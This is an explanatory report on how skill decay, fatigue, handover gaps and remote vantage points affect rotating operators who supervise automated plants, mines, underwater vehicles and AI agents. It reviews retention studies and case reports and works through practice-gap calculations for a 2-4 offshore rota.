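# Skill retention and handover error when human operators rotate in supervising AI and other automated systems

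## Who rotates when supervising automated systems, and what can go wrong

People who supervise automated platforms, mines, underwater vehicles and vessels often work in rotation, with days or weeks on duty followed by a stretch of leave. Some also alternate between the site and a distant control room. Their work is *supervisory control*, in which the automation acts while a person monitors it, sets its goals and intervenes when something goes wrong. Supervising AI agents is the same general kind of work. Supervisors get out of practice even when they never go away, and rotating crews had trouble with handovers and tiredness long before automation. The difficulty is greatest when supervisors rotate, because people who seldom use their skills on duty then leave for weeks at a time.

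### Six weeks on a 2-4 rota

A *rotation*, or rota, is a repeating schedule of duty and leave. An unbroken period of duty days is a *tour*, and the leave between two tours is a *break*. Norwegian offshore companies use a rotation they call 2-4, with two weeks on and four weeks off. According to *Getting the timing right* (Meland, 2019), a short history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, crews in the early North Sea years mostly worked one week on and one week off, and the companies under the offshore agreements moved to 2-4 after 2002. Crews on 2-4 work fourteen 12-hour days, or 168 hours, every six weeks, which comes to 1,460 hours a year. Offshore Norge's *Agreement of 2024 Operator companies (Forbundet Styrke)* (2024), a collective agreement that ran to 31 May 2026, gives the same annual figure.

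An imaginary control-room operator on this rota is in charge of a gas plant that needs no intervention on most days. Someone has to sit at her desk round the clock, so two people share it in 12-hour shifts. Each is away for four weeks in every six, so the company needs three pairs, or six people, to fill the post.

On the first day of her tour, she takes over from the man who has held the post for the past two weeks. This is a *crew-change handover*, the transfer between people who replace each other for a whole tour. Four weeks ago she handed over to a different colleague, who has since finished his own tour, so whatever she told him has reached her predecessor second-hand, if at all. *Operational guidance for assessing management of shift work and fatigue*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a 2/2 rota as the basic offshore schedule. On that rota, two people alternate,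 and each takes the desk back from the person they handed it to. On the 2-4 rota, the desk has also changed hands 56 times while she was ashore, twice a day for 28 days.

She returns with a four-week-old *mental model*, her working idea of how the system behaves and where it fails. A colleague may have retuned a controller or silenced a faulty alarm since she left. She also needs *situation awareness*. *Study of the Advantages and Disadvantages of Shore-Based ROV Inspections and Operations* (Thieme, Grøtli and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, which comes down to noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what it will do next. An operator can have a good mental model but poor situation awareness if, for example, she knows exactly how a separator behaves but hasn't learned that this one has been running on its spare pump since Tuesday.

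Every twelve hours during the tour there is a *shift handover*, the transfer of information and responsibility between successive shifts. Halfway through the tour, the operator may swap from nights to days, a *mid-tour shift change*, and then has to sleep during the hours she used to work. On the tenth day, a control room on land might take over one of the compressors for the night. This is a *control transfer*, in which authority over equipment passes between the site and a remote room. Because no one is leaving work at that point, there is no obvious occasion for a briefing, and the operators in each room may come to believe that those in the other are watching the compressor.

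By the last days of her tour she is tired, and she may have to stay longer. The Norwegian agreement lets a company keep her on board, within reason, if weather grounds the helicopter or her relief falls ill. In 2025 Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator, reported that its audits and industry figures showed excessive overtime beyond twelve hours a day and tours of more than fourteen days.

The four weeks ashore lead to *skill decay*, the loss of trained performance after a period without practice. For routine work, that break may be the whole problem. For rare tasks, the *practice gap* is much longer. This is the time since an operator last performed a given task, counting time both on duty and on leave. She is on duty for 168 of the 1,008 hours in the cycle, or one hour in six. If the plant needs a manual restart six times a year, at random times, she will carry out one a year on average.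 Her average practice gap for that task is therefore a year, although she is never away for more than a month. Skills differ a good deal in how fast they fade over such a gap.

### Why automation removes the practice it calls for

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this trap, predates remote control rooms and focuses on process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

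Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators used the fewest possible actions and the output moved smoothly to its new value, whereas with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". When the process starts to swing, this operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own correction. They are also probably taking over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

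Knowledge also deteriorates without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they develop an understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching would be enough without practical exercises. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

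Her third point is about knowing the plant's current state. An operator in active control has a mental picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions already taken, that takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called by an alarm to a plant under automatic control has not had that time, and must act on minimal information if a quick response is needed.

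Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She made an exception for systems with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of practice in their ordinary work. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It doesn't discuss rotation, so applying its conclusions to rotating operators requires some care.

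Rotation reduces each operator's practice only slightly. A continuous shift worker on land in Norway averages 33.6 hours a week, so a round-the-clock post needs five people before allowing for holidays, compared with six on the 2-4 rota. Each person's share of rare events therefore drops only from a fifth to a sixth. The larger difference is that the absence comes in one block. An operator returning on a 2-4 rota has four weeks to catch up on, while the operators Bainbridge described as arriving early were catching up at an ordinary change of shift.

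### Four causes of the same mistake

A returning operator who reacts late to an alarm or opens the wrong valve may be out of practice, tired, missing information about the plant, or viewing it from an unfamiliar place. These four causes can look identical to an observer, but they need different remedies. A refresher course, for example, does not help an operator whose problem is tiredness.

Bainbridge mainly blamed lack of practice. *Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations* (Johnsen and Winge, 2023) gives an example from oil and gas, where operators rotate between remote operations centres and periodic trips offshore. Drawing on interviews and experience reports from the centres, it reports that operators there quickly lose practical competence and cannot do a full job in the plant, such as maintenance, when they go offshore. Sleep and a good briefing would not help these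 operators much. The finding summarises what users and managers reported, without test scores or a measure of how quickly competence is lost.

Fatigue can affect even operators who are well practised. Some of the people Thieme and colleagues interviewed described inspectors who spend several days watching video from an underwater vehicle. The inspectors tire, and on a long pipeline they struggle to stay attentive and catch every detail. They have had plenty of recent practice, but more time on the task would make their performance worse.

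A 2014 collision at an Australian open-pit mine is a clear case of people lacking information about the current state of an automated system. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes it, based on the regulator's account. A driverless haul truck turned into the path of a water cart with a driver at the wheel. The control system already contained a new turning loop for the truck, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground or told people what it was for. The truck was doing about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart had a screen for following the truck's route, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The regulator did not list tiredness or rusty driving skills among the causes. The same kind of information can be lost in a handover, as happened before the Piper Alpha platform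 disaster of 1988.

A changed vantage point is the easiest cause to overlook, because the operator may be skilled, rested and fully briefed. At the Northparkes copper and gold mine in New South Wales, operators in a surface control room fill the buckets of underground loaders by remote control, and the loaders then drive themselves to the dump point and back. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators found it hard to detect from the surface when the wheels were spinning, which damages them. The remedy was a slip sensor and an on-screen drawing of the loader whose wheels change colour. One operator had learned to tell when the bucket reached the ground by a shake in the camera picture. The case study describes remote operators and does not follow anyone who alternates between cab and control room. Someone who did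 would have to change cues with every move.

The four causes also rise and fall at different points in the six weeks, which makes it harder to learn from incident records. On the first day of a tour, the operator has gone longest without practice and her information is most out of date, but she has probably slept well. By the last day she is practised and well informed, but she has worked two weeks of 12-hour shifts. Counting errors by day of tour doesn't separate the causes. To do that, someone has to record how the operator had slept, when she last did the task, what her colleagues had told her and which control room she came from.

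### Where supervisors rotate

Offshore platforms have the longest history of such rotas. A few Norwegian platforms now have their main control room on land, and AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land* describes two of them, Ivar Aasen and Valemon. Mining has automated on a larger scale. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues counted 183 installations of autonomous or semi-autonomous equipment fleets up to 2022, and put the number of driverless haul trucks that year at 1,070, including 706 in Australia. Many remote mines fly their crews in and out, so their supervisors have breaks and crew changes much as offshore workers do.

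Moving the control room for remotely operated underwater vehicles (ROVs) from ship to shore can change the pilots' rota. Pilots on a ship typically work 12-hour shifts for two weeks. Thieme and colleagues compare this with a shore-based pattern of eight-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The shore-based pattern should leave pilots less tired, but round-the-clock operation then takes three shifts a day instead of two, which adds a handover. In 2025, an estimated 90 to 99 per cent of ROV work on the Norwegian shelf was still done conventionally from ships.

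The share may fall as work moves onshore. Ocean Energy Resources' *Advanced subsea operation without sending personnel offshore* (2026) reports that the oil company Aker BP and its contractor DeepOcean stabilised a subsea well from a centre in Haugesund in around 12 hours, a job that would traditionally have taken an offshore rotation of up to 14 days. The comparison probably overstates the time saved, since specialists often stay offshore for a full tour when the job needs them for only a few days. Still, those specialists no longer do the tour or take the long break that follows it. Some of the people Thieme and colleagues interviewed, though, expected staff in a shore centre to move quickly between facilities and know each one less well. Slides on the Hywind Tampen floating wind farm, published in 2025 by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, also list confusion between facilities as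 a risk of running several from one room.

Uncrewed vessels are the newest setting. In the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, British authorities have published competency tables for the people who run these vessels from shore. The 2025 edition of *CRIOP*, a Norwegian method from SINTEF for checking control rooms, includes scenarios for autonomous ferries.

### Supervising AI

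The same edition of CRIOP has an appendix of guidelines on collaboration between people and AI, so control-room specialists evidently regard AI as part of their field. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's ideas to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person monitors them. The analogy is fair as far as practice goes, because someone who reviews an agent's work all day and rarely does the work himself is in the same position as her plant operator.

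It holds less well for monitoring. Bainbridge noted that someone monitoring a system needs to know what correct behaviour looks like, and in a process plant a display can help by showing the target value and its tolerance. A maintenance plan or software has no tolerance band, and a plausible wrong answer may not set off an alarm. AI systems can also change faster than pumps. If the supplier updates a model during an operator's four weeks of leave, the operator's understanding of the system may be out of date even though nothing physical on the site has changed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues already ask for continuing training and competency checks whenever mining automation is modified, and the case for these is at least as strong with AI. However, a person who supervises purely digital agents usually has no physical site to return to, so the change of vantage point matters less.

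### How much anyone has measured

There is little direct evidence on rotating supervisors, and even less where AI is involved. Johnsen and Winge searched the literature from 2000 to 2022, selected 25 highly relevant papers from an initial 80, and found no systematic review of the safety of either automation or remote operations. One informant told Thieme and colleagues that he saw no problem with mixing offshore and onshore shifts, since his company had long practice with rotation. The researchers thought that situation awareness might suffer. Neither view was based on measurements, and the researchers recommend that future work collect the experience of ROV pilots.

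Most of the evidence therefore comes from research on one part of the problem at a time. Studies of offshore crews, such as those that HSE's *Offshore working time in relation to performance, health and safety* reviews, cover schedules, sleep and alertness, but many of the people in them did manual work. Experiments on skill retention measure how performance fades, often in trainees who learned a single task. Hospital studies count omissions at handover, but handing over a patient differs from handing over a gas plant. Simulator studies in aviation and process control come closest to supervisory control, but their participants have seldom just returned from a month at home. Accident investigations show several causes acting together in real crews, but they cover only events that ended badly.

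## Finding the skills that fade and how often each operator uses them

Whoever chooses a rota first has to work out which skills supervisors could lose without anyone noticing. That depends on which tasks they may have to do, how often each supervisor does them, and how fast the skills fade between uses. Plant records are a fairly good guide to frequency, but the evidence on fading comes mainly from experiments.

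### Listing the tasks

The automation's functions are a better starting point than a job description, which mostly covers ordinary days. For each function, the question is what the operator would have to do if it stopped, or if it kept running but did the wrong thing. The answers form a list of manual takeovers and faults to diagnose. Start-up and shutdown go on the list too, since a plant that runs well seldom needs either. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (2000), name much the same tasks as the rare ones in process control.

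The entries need to be narrow enough to count. An event log will show how often someone controlled a separator's level by hand after its controller failed, but not how often operators "handled an upset". Each entry also lists how many times a year the task is needed, how long the operator has before harm follows, and whether she gets any notice. It also helps to record whether the task is mainly handling, following steps or working something out, because these skills fade differently.

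Logs are less useful when an AI system drafts maintenance plans. They include the bad plans that reviewers caught, but a missed one doesn't appear until something breaks, so the log understates how often reviewers needed the skill.

### How often one operator gets to practise

If the plant needs six manual takeovers a year, at random times, an operator on the 2-4 rota, who works one-sixth of the hours, can expect to handle 1.0 of them. An operator on a five-shift roster on land, who works one-fifth of the hours, can expect to handle 1.2.

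Some operators will get two or three takeovers in a year and others none. If takeovers occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number each operator gets follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of getting none in a year is e^−m, where m is the expected number. The chance is 37 per cent on the 2-4 rota and 30 per cent on the five-shift roster. In a typical year, about two of the six offshore operators will not take over at all.

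The calculation assumes that takeovers are equally likely at any hour, that everyone works exactly their rostered share, that one person deals with each event, and that nobody practises anywhere else. It also assumes that takeovers are independent, which matters most. A compressor that trips at two o'clock may well trip again at four. If the six takeovers come as three pairs, each within a single shift, the share of operators who see none rises to 61 per cent offshore and 55 per cent on land. Fixing the total at exactly six a year changes the shares much less, to 33 and 26 per cent.

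Having a second operator on duty can also change how often each one practises a skill. With two people always on duty, each still gets one takeover a year if both actively take part, but only half as many if one does the work while the other answers the telephone. For an existing plant, it is better to use the log to record the date each named operator last did each task.

### What an effect size means

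*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is the standard summary of research on how skills fade. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The researchers kept 52 of 270 candidate articles and, after dropping 11 outliers, had 178 independent results covering 8,719 people. In a typical study, people trained to some standard, took a test, stopped practising altogether and took the test again later. About 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories.

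To compare tests scored on different scales, the researchers converted each result into an effect size, d. This is the average score at the retest minus the average score straight after training, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. If trainees average 80 points straight after training, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 at the retest, d is −1.0. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee at the retest would do better than about 16 per cent of the group did straight after training.

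An effect size does not show whether the returner is still good enough. When trainees all score within a point or two of each other, a trivial drop gives a large d. Arthur and colleagues' d of −1.4 after more than a year implies that about 92 per cent of freshly trained people would outscore the average returner, but they mistakenly took it to mean that people performed at less than 92 per cent of their earlier level.

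Arthur and colleagues grouped the results by time without practice:

| Time without practice | Results | People | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 45 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 3,325 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 680 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 766 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 2,656 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 302 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 670 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | 275 | −1.27 |

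The researchers concluded that longer gaps bring greater loss, and the correlation across the eight rows is in that direction. But the middle of the table does not fit this pattern. People who waited one to three months lost less than people who waited under a week. Waiting longer presumably did not improve their memory. Each row pools different tasks and people, so the rows do not form a forgetting curve. The researchers had hoped to fit one but decided the data were too skewed.

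The average for the 15 to 28 day row, which seems to fit a 2-4 rota, is a weak guide to any particular task on an operator's list. The average d is −0.93, but the calculated range around it runs from −2.90, a very large loss, to +1.03, an improvement.

### Which kinds of task fade fastest

The comparisons between kinds of task are more useful, though they combine all the time intervals. Skill loss was greater on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (average d = −1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75), and greater on tests of accuracy (−1.00) than on tests of speed (−0.32). Diagnosis therefore looks vulnerable, since it is a cognitive task and the operator has to get it right.

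In a third comparison, people retained fixed sequences with a clear beginning and end, such as pre-flight checks, better (−0.71) than open-ended tasks such as tracking and problem solving (−1.04). Most earlier research had found the opposite. The researchers suspected that the mix of studies explained this, because 85 of the open-ended results involved cognitive tasks and only 35 involved physical ones, while the fixed sequences were more evenly divided. The result is therefore not a sound basis for assuming that operators will remember a start-up sequence.

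Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. Earlier reviewers called it the most important influence on retention, but Arthur and colleagues found that it made little difference. Only 30 of their results reported the amount of overlearning, and the amount varied little among them, so their finding is weak evidence against overlearning. Most of the individual experiments in a later review, Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, favour longer training. In one, on simulated space missions, the group with 60 training trials lost twice as much as the group with 120.

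Very little of this research resembles control-room work. Diagnosing a plant fault is an open-ended cognitive task from a real job, judged by accuracy, and only 15 of the 178 results fit that description. The participants had also usually just learned the task, while an offshore operator may have known hers for twenty years. Arthur and colleagues cite research in which people with earlier training remembered more later than people without it, even though both groups had scored the same at the end of the course.

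One experiment in Gawron's review bears directly on the length of a 2-4 break. Sitterley and Berge (1972) tested people on flying a simulated space vehicle to orbit and on its emergency procedures. Continuous control got only moderately worse until about three months had passed, but performance on procedures had dropped sharply after one month. However, in another experiment in the same review, people who learned an 83-step paint-line process showed no significant loss after 70 days.

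In *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) trained 38 novices to keep a simulated aircraft's roll and pitch on target by hand, then retested them over the following six months. Their skill fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and they relearned it faster than they had first learned it.

The experiment by Sauer and colleagues is the closest to plant supervision, and its results are the most encouraging. Participants, mostly engineering and science students, spent about six hours learning to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Automatic controllers kept five variables, such as oxygen and pressure, within limits, and participants stepped in when something failed. Of the 25 who trained, 17 returned eight months later without having practised.

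Performance did not decline overall. The share of time that variables spent out of range fell from 5.2 to 3.0 per cent, mainly because people coped better with the hardest failures. On the faults they had practised in training, that share rose from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. The time taken to identify a fault rose from 92 to 131 seconds among people who had trained by following procedures, but only from 109 to 113 seconds among those who had learned how the system worked. Participants had a fault-finding guide during training and testing, and three minutes to warm up before the retest. An operator with a good written guide and a few minutes to warm up may therefore manage much better than the averages in the meta-analysis suggest, but the experiment offers little reassurance about operators who have neither.

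### People who stay at work but stop doing the task

Airline pilots are the best-studied example of people who lose practice while still on duty. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours in total and 623 in the past year, but only two said they ever flew with all the automatic aids off to maintain their skills.

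Their handling of the aircraft was mostly intact. When they flew an arrival by hand using only the basic instruments, they went off course on one of 48 assignments. They had more trouble holding speed, especially in the busy climb after an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they were off the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 12 of 32 assignments during that climb.

The pilots did worse when navigating without the flight management computer. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none had practised it recently. They could still tune the equipment, and 15 of them reached the beacon without difficulty. The errors came later, when they had to keep track of where the aircraft was and what to do next. Seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors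 the researchers counted.

The researchers also switched off the warnings that announce instrument failures and then introduced three faults. Almost every pilot said something was wrong. With the faulty altimeter, five of the 16 did not check the working altimeters, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots flew towards a stall until the stall warning sounded. Half of them set it off at least four times before solving the problem. On this evidence, an operator who promptly acknowledges an alarm may still be unable to find its cause.

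The researchers periodically asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggested that pilots may retain the skill by following the flight closely while the computer flies. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to strong, and weaker pilots may be more prone to mind-wandering.

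A bigger objection is that nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. The pilots may have made some of the same errors before the move. The study shows which skills were weak in experienced pilots who seldom used them, but not how much skill they had lost.

A study of chemical plant control does compare people with their earlier selves. It concerned advanced process control, software that makes many of the adjustments operators would otherwise make. The Center for Operator Performance commissioned the study from James Henry at Lamar University in Texas. Emerson, a control-system supplier, describes the Center as a consortium of operating companies and vendors. The Center's founder, Dave Strobhar, described the results in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control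 Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023).

Engineering students spent about three weeks learning to run a simulated debutaniser, a column that separates butane from heavier liquids. They then let software run it for different lengths of time. According to Strobhar, students lost about 10 per cent of their skill after one week. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent, and it stayed at about that level for periods of up to six weeks.

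If the same were true of offshore operators, one uneventful two-week tour would cause the whole loss and the four weeks ashore would add nothing to it. But this evidence rests on an interview in which Strobhar doesn't say how many students there were, how much they varied, or how accuracy was defined. Students who get 60 per cent after three weeks are also much less skilled than experienced operators. He expects real operators to score higher and follow the same pattern, because the Center has seen this in other work. The early loss is plausible for newcomers, but for someone with years of manual operation, a halving in two weeks is hard to believe without seeing the data.

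### Losing skill to AI assistance

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspected growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before four Polish centres introduced the software with those from the three months after.

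They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results of 1,443 unassisted examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the software was introduced (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 10.5, rounded to the nearest half point, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small.

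The study was a before-and-after comparison that did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed to the drop in detection. The most obvious possibility is a change in the patients. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma being found. After the researchers allowed for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 31 per cent lower after exposure to AI, but they could not allow for differences that nobody recorded.

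Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have looked less carefully on days when the software wasn't marking the screen for them. The researchers' conclusion refers to a negative effect on the doctors' behaviour, which could include either a loss of skill or less careful looking. The difference matters for a rota because practice would help with a lost skill but do little for a habit of relying on the machine.

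*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. Other colonoscopy research suggests the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. These results do not refute the Polish ones, because trainees could learn from the software's marks while experts come to rely on them.

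The Polish study is a reason to test supervisors of AI agents with the AI switched off, but it can't show how much skill they will lose, because the doctors had no long break and continued to do every examination themselves.

### Does the four-week break matter?

The practice-gap calculation suggests that the break should hardly matter for rare tasks. We can check this by comparing the operator's average gap on the last day of one tour with her gap on the first day of the next. For the six-a-year takeover, she expects 42/365, or about 0.115, takeovers in each six-week cycle, so the chance of meeting at least one in any tour is only 11 per cent. On average, the tour with her last takeover ended 8.2 six-week cycles, or 344 days, before the end of the current one, and the takeover happened about a week before that tour ended. Her average gap is therefore 351 days at the end of a tour and 379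 days at the start of the next, four weeks later.

The same calculation for tasks of different frequency, again assuming random timing and a one-sixth share, gives these averages:

| How often the plant needs the task | Gap on the last day of a tour | Gap on the first day of the next |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2 days | 30 days |
| Weekly | 30 days | 58 days |
| Six times a year | 351 days | 379 days |
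| Once a year | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |

The break lengthens the gap between an operator's takeovers by 8 per cent. Moving to a five-shift roster would reduce the average gap to 304 days, which is still most of a year. If the plant became more reliable and needed three takeovers a year instead of six, the average gap on the 2-4 rota would double to two years. A company worried about rare tasks therefore gains little by shortening the break.

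If skill drops quickly and then levels off, as Wijlens and colleagues found for hand control, the extra 28 days cause little further loss in less frequent tasks because most of the decline has already happened. For daily and weekly tasks, the same 28 days come much earlier, while skill is still dropping quickly. Sitterley and Berge's finding on procedures suggests that skill in some of these tasks could decline noticeably during a single break, although an experienced operator would probably recover it within a shift or two.

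A month's leave may still impair performance on rare tasks, because a manual takeover also draws on everyday skills, such as finding the right display quickly and recognising a normal trend. Operators have practised these skills recently at the end of a tour, but have not used them for a month when the next one starts. An operator could therefore perform worse on the first day back than on the last day before leave, even if equally rusty at the takeover itself on both days. None of these studies tested the same operators on a rare task before and after a month's leave, so the size of that effect is unknown.

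### Putting the list in order

One way to rank tasks is to start with those where a slow or wrong response could do serious harm, then set aside any that come with enough notice for the operator to read the procedure and rehearse. The rest can be ordered by practice gap, with diagnosis and long procedures moved up and simple handling moved down. This is safer than multiplying scores for rarity, consequence and decay, because results on decay vary so widely that its score would be close to guesswork, and multiplying would hide that.

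For the imaginary gas plant, with invented frequencies, the list might look like this:

| Task | Times a year at the plant | Times a year per operator (2-4) | Operators with none in a year | Warning and time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one controller in manual | 365 | 61 | almost none | Ample |
| Diagnose a faulty instrument | 12 | 2 | 14% | No warning, minutes |
| Take over when automation fails | 6 | 1 | 37% | No warning, minutes |
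| Restart the whole plant | 2 | 0.33 | 72% | Days of warning |
| Decide on an emergency shutdown | 0.5 | 0.08 | 92% | No warning, often under a minute |

The restart is rarer than the takeover and has more steps to forget, but it should rank lower because the crew know about it days ahead and the company can make sure that someone who has done one recently is on board.

Emergency shutdown goes at the top because it is hard to decide that the plant can't be saved, although pressing the button takes no skill. On these figures, each operator makes that decision once in twelve years, so few will ever learn it from experience at work.

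Diagnosis and takeover are harder to rank, but diagnosis should probably come second, ahead of takeover. Operators diagnose faulty instruments twice as often as they take over, which would normally put diagnosis lower. But a takeover usually starts with working out what has failed, and many of Casner's pilots struggled with that. An operator who is good at manual control but wrong about the fault will confidently make the wrong corrections.

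## What an operator knows on site and in a remote room

How soon an operator notices a fault depends partly on where she sits. A driver may feel something, such as the spinning wheels at Northparkes, that an operator on the surface can notice only if it shows on her screen. But the remote operator may know things the driver cannot, such as what the other loaders are doing.

### One fault from two places

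The table applies the three levels of situation awareness to one fault, a loader whose wheels spin as it fills its bucket. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe the slip display, the shake in the camera picture and the lost feel of the road. The other entries are inferences about what each person could know.

| Level | Driver in the cab | Operator at a remote screen | Neither, unless someone tells them |
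|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Slip felt through the seat, engine noise, water on the floor | Camera pictures, loader readings, wheels that change colour if there is a slip sensor | Damage inside a tyre from earlier spinning |
| Understanding | Whether the floor is slippery or the bucket is pressing too hard | Whether the bucket has touched down; whether other loaders are slipping too | Why the floor is wet, if the water comes from another level |
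| Anticipating | Whether this stretch of road is getting worse | Where the loader goes next and what a stoppage would cost | When another crew plans to water the road |

The remote operator is weakest at the second level. If the bucket presses too hard on the ground, it lifts the front wheels and they slip. She should then ease the bucket, but wheels also slip on a wet floor, where easing it may not help. The driver can usually look out and tell the cause, while the remote operator sees the same coloured wheels in both cases.

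Controllers of driverless haul trucks cannot see how slippery a road is, so they depend on people in the pit to tell them when to slow the trucks down. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of incidents with these trucks in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. Ten involved trucks losing their grip, typically on wet roads. In one, a truck slid out of its lane on a road that a water truck had recently sprayed.

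Remote operators do not need every cue they lose. In a trial of remote bulldozer control that compared combinations of picture, sound and motion, picture quality made the most difference, and adding motion did not improve performance. The loaders at the Northparkes mine carry microphones, but operators leave the sound off because the noise bothers them more than it helps. However, the trial was designed around pushing material in bulk, and a sound that does not help in normal work could still be the first sign of a failing bearing.

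Extra signals can also do harm. Northparkes cut the number of fault alarms on its operators' screens because many mattered only to engineers. Operators had become so used to dismissing alarms that at least one reportedly failed to react to a critical error.

### Loader operators at one Australian mine

Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas of the University of Queensland studied how people keep track of automated machines they cannot see. They presented their paper, *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, at the 2026 World Mining Congress. Their wider project includes trucks, drills and coal-cutting equipment in Australia and Chile, but the paper's results come from one underground mine that began automating its loaders in 2022.

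The researchers read documents, watched people at work for three days and interviewed ten of them: five control-room operators, a dispatcher, an electrician, two members of the automation team and a site supervisor. They then sorted the material by theme and used a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing a signal and acting on it.

Operators kept track of the loaders partly through screens and partly by talking to colleagues. The screens showed camera views, live readings and traffic-light alerts, but there were no audible alarms. Most operators knew the alerts for camera and sensor faults, while only some mentioned conditions in the tunnel. Operators also relied on the system to highlight anything abnormal, which is a weak defence against a bad road. They said they could not see the road clearly enough to prevent tyre slip. The mine later added a camera to the back of the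 loader.

The operators disagreed about workload. One found it much the same as driving. Another found the control room harder because it was difficult to concentrate after long periods of monitoring. A third pointed out that conditions underground had also added pressure. Some operators ran one loader and others ran up to three, so they may have disagreed because their jobs differed.

The operators also varied in how they handed over, although all of them had the information an incoming colleague would need about the state of the system and its hazards. The researchers saw that the mine allowed little time for the exchange. A poor handover is especially risky in a remote room. A driver who isn't told about a rough patch of road will feel it on the first trip, but a remote operator may not find out until a tyre fails.

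Automation does not have to shorten the handover. When Northparkes prepared to automate, staff realised that loaders could keep working through the shift change, which would remove the time pressure and allow longer handovers. The short handovers at the other mine therefore look more like a scheduling choice than a result of the technology.

Control-room operators also felt cut off from the underground crew, who worked a different shift. They mostly talked to supervisors, dispatchers and technicians, and some had lost interest in the weekly meeting. But anyone who enters an area to collect a loader needs to know what the remote operator has been doing there. The site supervisor linked the two groups by starting each shift in the control room, spending most of it underground and returning a few hours before the end.

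These findings come from a few interviews and a short period of observation. Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues did not test what operators knew at a given moment, though methods for this exist, and they did not compare silent alarms with audible ones. Their view that losing sound and vibration leaves operators vulnerable is reasonable, but the bulldozer trial is a reason not to take it for granted.

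### Drilling staff who moved ashore

Offshore drilling went through a similar change twenty years earlier. In 2004 and 2005, researchers studied four onshore centres in Norway and the UK that supported drilling rigs. They held 25 interviews, observed for three months, and surveyed the attitudes of people working on two wells at BP's Andrew platform. The Andrew project had moved three monitoring posts from the platform to a converted meeting room on land.

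Some staff felt the loss of cues that no display had replaced. One explained that offshore you can feel how the rig is moving, and that a different noise alerts the people monitoring the drilling fluid to a change. Staff on land could also no longer check their own equipment, so when it went wrong they had to talk an offshore colleague through the problem by telephone. In one case, the colleague could not work out what they wanted him to look at.

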